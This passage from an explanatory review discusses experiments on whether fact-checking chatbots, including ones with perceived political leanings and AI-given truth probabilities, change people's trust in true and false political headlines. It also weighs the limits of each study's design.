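The chatbot's perceived politics had a small effect across all headlines but a noticeable one for unwelcome news. When a headline was two steps from the participant's position, the chatbot's politics made almost no difference. When it was four steps away, each step between the participant and the chatbot reduced the gain in trust by about 0.1 points. For such a headline, a chatbot that seemed three steps from the participant would raise trust by about 0.3 points less than one that seemed to share the participant's views. The average gain was 0.93 points.

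For these unwelcome true headlines, chatbots that seemed a middling distance from the participant worked better than distant ones, but chatbots that seemed close did not work significantly better than distant ones. The linear regression does not capture this pattern. So there is evidence that chatbots were less effective when they seemed partisan on the opposing side, but little evidence that they were more effective when they seemed to be on the participant's side.

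The formula also gives a positive value for headlines very close to the participant's own position, but this may be an artefact of fitting a straight line. When He and colleagues compared chatbots directly on politically close headlines, they found no significant difference. A real effect would make sense if good news for your party is more convincing when an opponent confirms it.

People said where they thought each chatbot stood politically only after using it, so some may have decided it was biased because they disliked its verdicts. Perceived distance would then be partly a result of being unpersuaded. The researchers found no such effect of perceived distance for false headlines, or in the experiment where people chose their chatbot. But most people in that experiment chose one close to their own views (88.8% of liberals chose the left-leaning chatbot and 64.2% of conservatives chose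 the right-leaning one), which left few mismatches to study.

The weak effect of political match may be consistent with the results for Grok's name and for warnings about ChatGPT's bias. The two chatbots in the study by He and colleagues had no famous owner, and nobody told participants that either was biased against their party. Both often cited the same professional fact-checkers, so someone who distrusted Breitbart could still look at the link to Snopes. A partisan chatbot without such sources might lose more of its influence over political opponents.

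### Why these chatbots helped when ChatGPT's checks did not

He and colleagues give three possible reasons why their chatbots improved people's judgements when ChatGPT's answers about political headlines had not. Their chatbots were set up for fact-checking and could search the web, unlike the general-purpose version of ChatGPT used in the earlier study. Their headlines were all from the previous six months, while those in the earlier study varied widely in age. Their participants could also ask a live chatbot as many questions as they liked, instead of seeing screenshots of its answers.

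The lack of search and the age of the headlines matter mainly because they affect accuracy. ChatGPT confirmed few of the true headlines in the earlier study, so it could rarely raise belief in them. But accuracy can't explain the whole difference, because ChatGPT's correct rejections of false headlines did not reduce belief in them, while the newer chatbots' correct rejections lowered trust by about 0.8 points.

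The live conversation may partly explain this, because typing a question required participants to pay some attention. The format of the answers could also matter. The newer chatbots opened with a one-word verdict, and nearly all of their first answers were under 300 words, while readers often had to work out the verdict from ChatGPT's answers themselves.

The results may also differ partly because the studies measured belief differently. The newer study asked people to rate their belief twice on a five-point scale, which can register a small loss of confidence that DeVerna and colleagues' single yes-or-no question would miss. But asking twice may also have prompted some people to change their answers. None of these features varied within the newer study, so it can't show how much each contributed.

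### Paid participants and an AI without a name

If people accept convenient news out of loyalty to their side, paying them to be right should make them more careful, and an AI's verdict should help. In *Artificial Intelligence, Misinformation, and Ideological Bias*, Manghi had 76 participants in a laboratory experiment at Luiss University in Rome classify 30 short news items as true or false. The items came in three rounds of ten, and participants earned €5 per round if they had correctly classified one item chosen at random, so a correct answer was worth 50 cents on average.

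In the first round, people had written all the items. In the second, ChatGPT had written the false ones, but participants didn't know this. In the third, each item came with a message giving the probability that it was true according to "the AI". The probabilities came from Grok, but Manghi did not tell participants this, so the results don't measure reactions to Grok's reputation.

The AI's probabilities did not make participants more accurate. Participants classified 81.8% of items correctly in the first round, 83.8% in the second and 80.4% in the third. Between the second and third rounds, the share of true items they wrongly rejected rose from about 12% to 18%, a change just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). Manghi suggests that seeing an AI check the news may have made participants more suspicious of all of it.

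Political bias did not fall either. Manghi measured participants' views on four issues and scored each item from −1 to 1 by how strongly a participant's views would push them toward the wrong answer. An opponent of immigration, for example, would get a high score on a true story that made immigration look good. Moving from 0 to 1 on this scale raised the chance of an error by about 6 percentage points in the first round and 15 in the third, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.022).

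This is weak evidence that the AI's probabilities made people more biased. All participants completed the rounds in the same order, and each round had its own 16 items. About 36% of the judgements in the third round concerned LGBT rights and gender identity, compared with 18% in the first and 7% in the second. Manghi adjusted for some topics being harder than others, but not for the possibility that political views affect judgements more on some topics. The estimated effect of political views also fell to about 1 point in the second round, when participants saw no AI verdict. That drop wasn't significant, but it suggests how much the estimate might vary with the items alone.

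The experiment also can't show how far people moved toward the AI, because they classified the third-round items only after seeing its probability. People made more errors when the AI's probability was close to 50%. They may have found such a number useless, but those items were probably hard for people as well as for Grok.

Everyone in the experiment could earn the same rewards, so it doesn't show whether payment changed how far people followed the AI. But political views predicted errors even when errors cost money, which makes it less likely that participants were only giving answers to support their side. Jain and colleagues varied the reward and found that wrong AI verdicts still misled people who were offered a bonus, but their sentences were not chosen for their politics. To find out whether money makes people less willing to follow an AI that seems to share their politics, or more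 willing to follow one that seems to oppose them, researchers would have to vary both the payment and the AI's apparent side in the same experiment.
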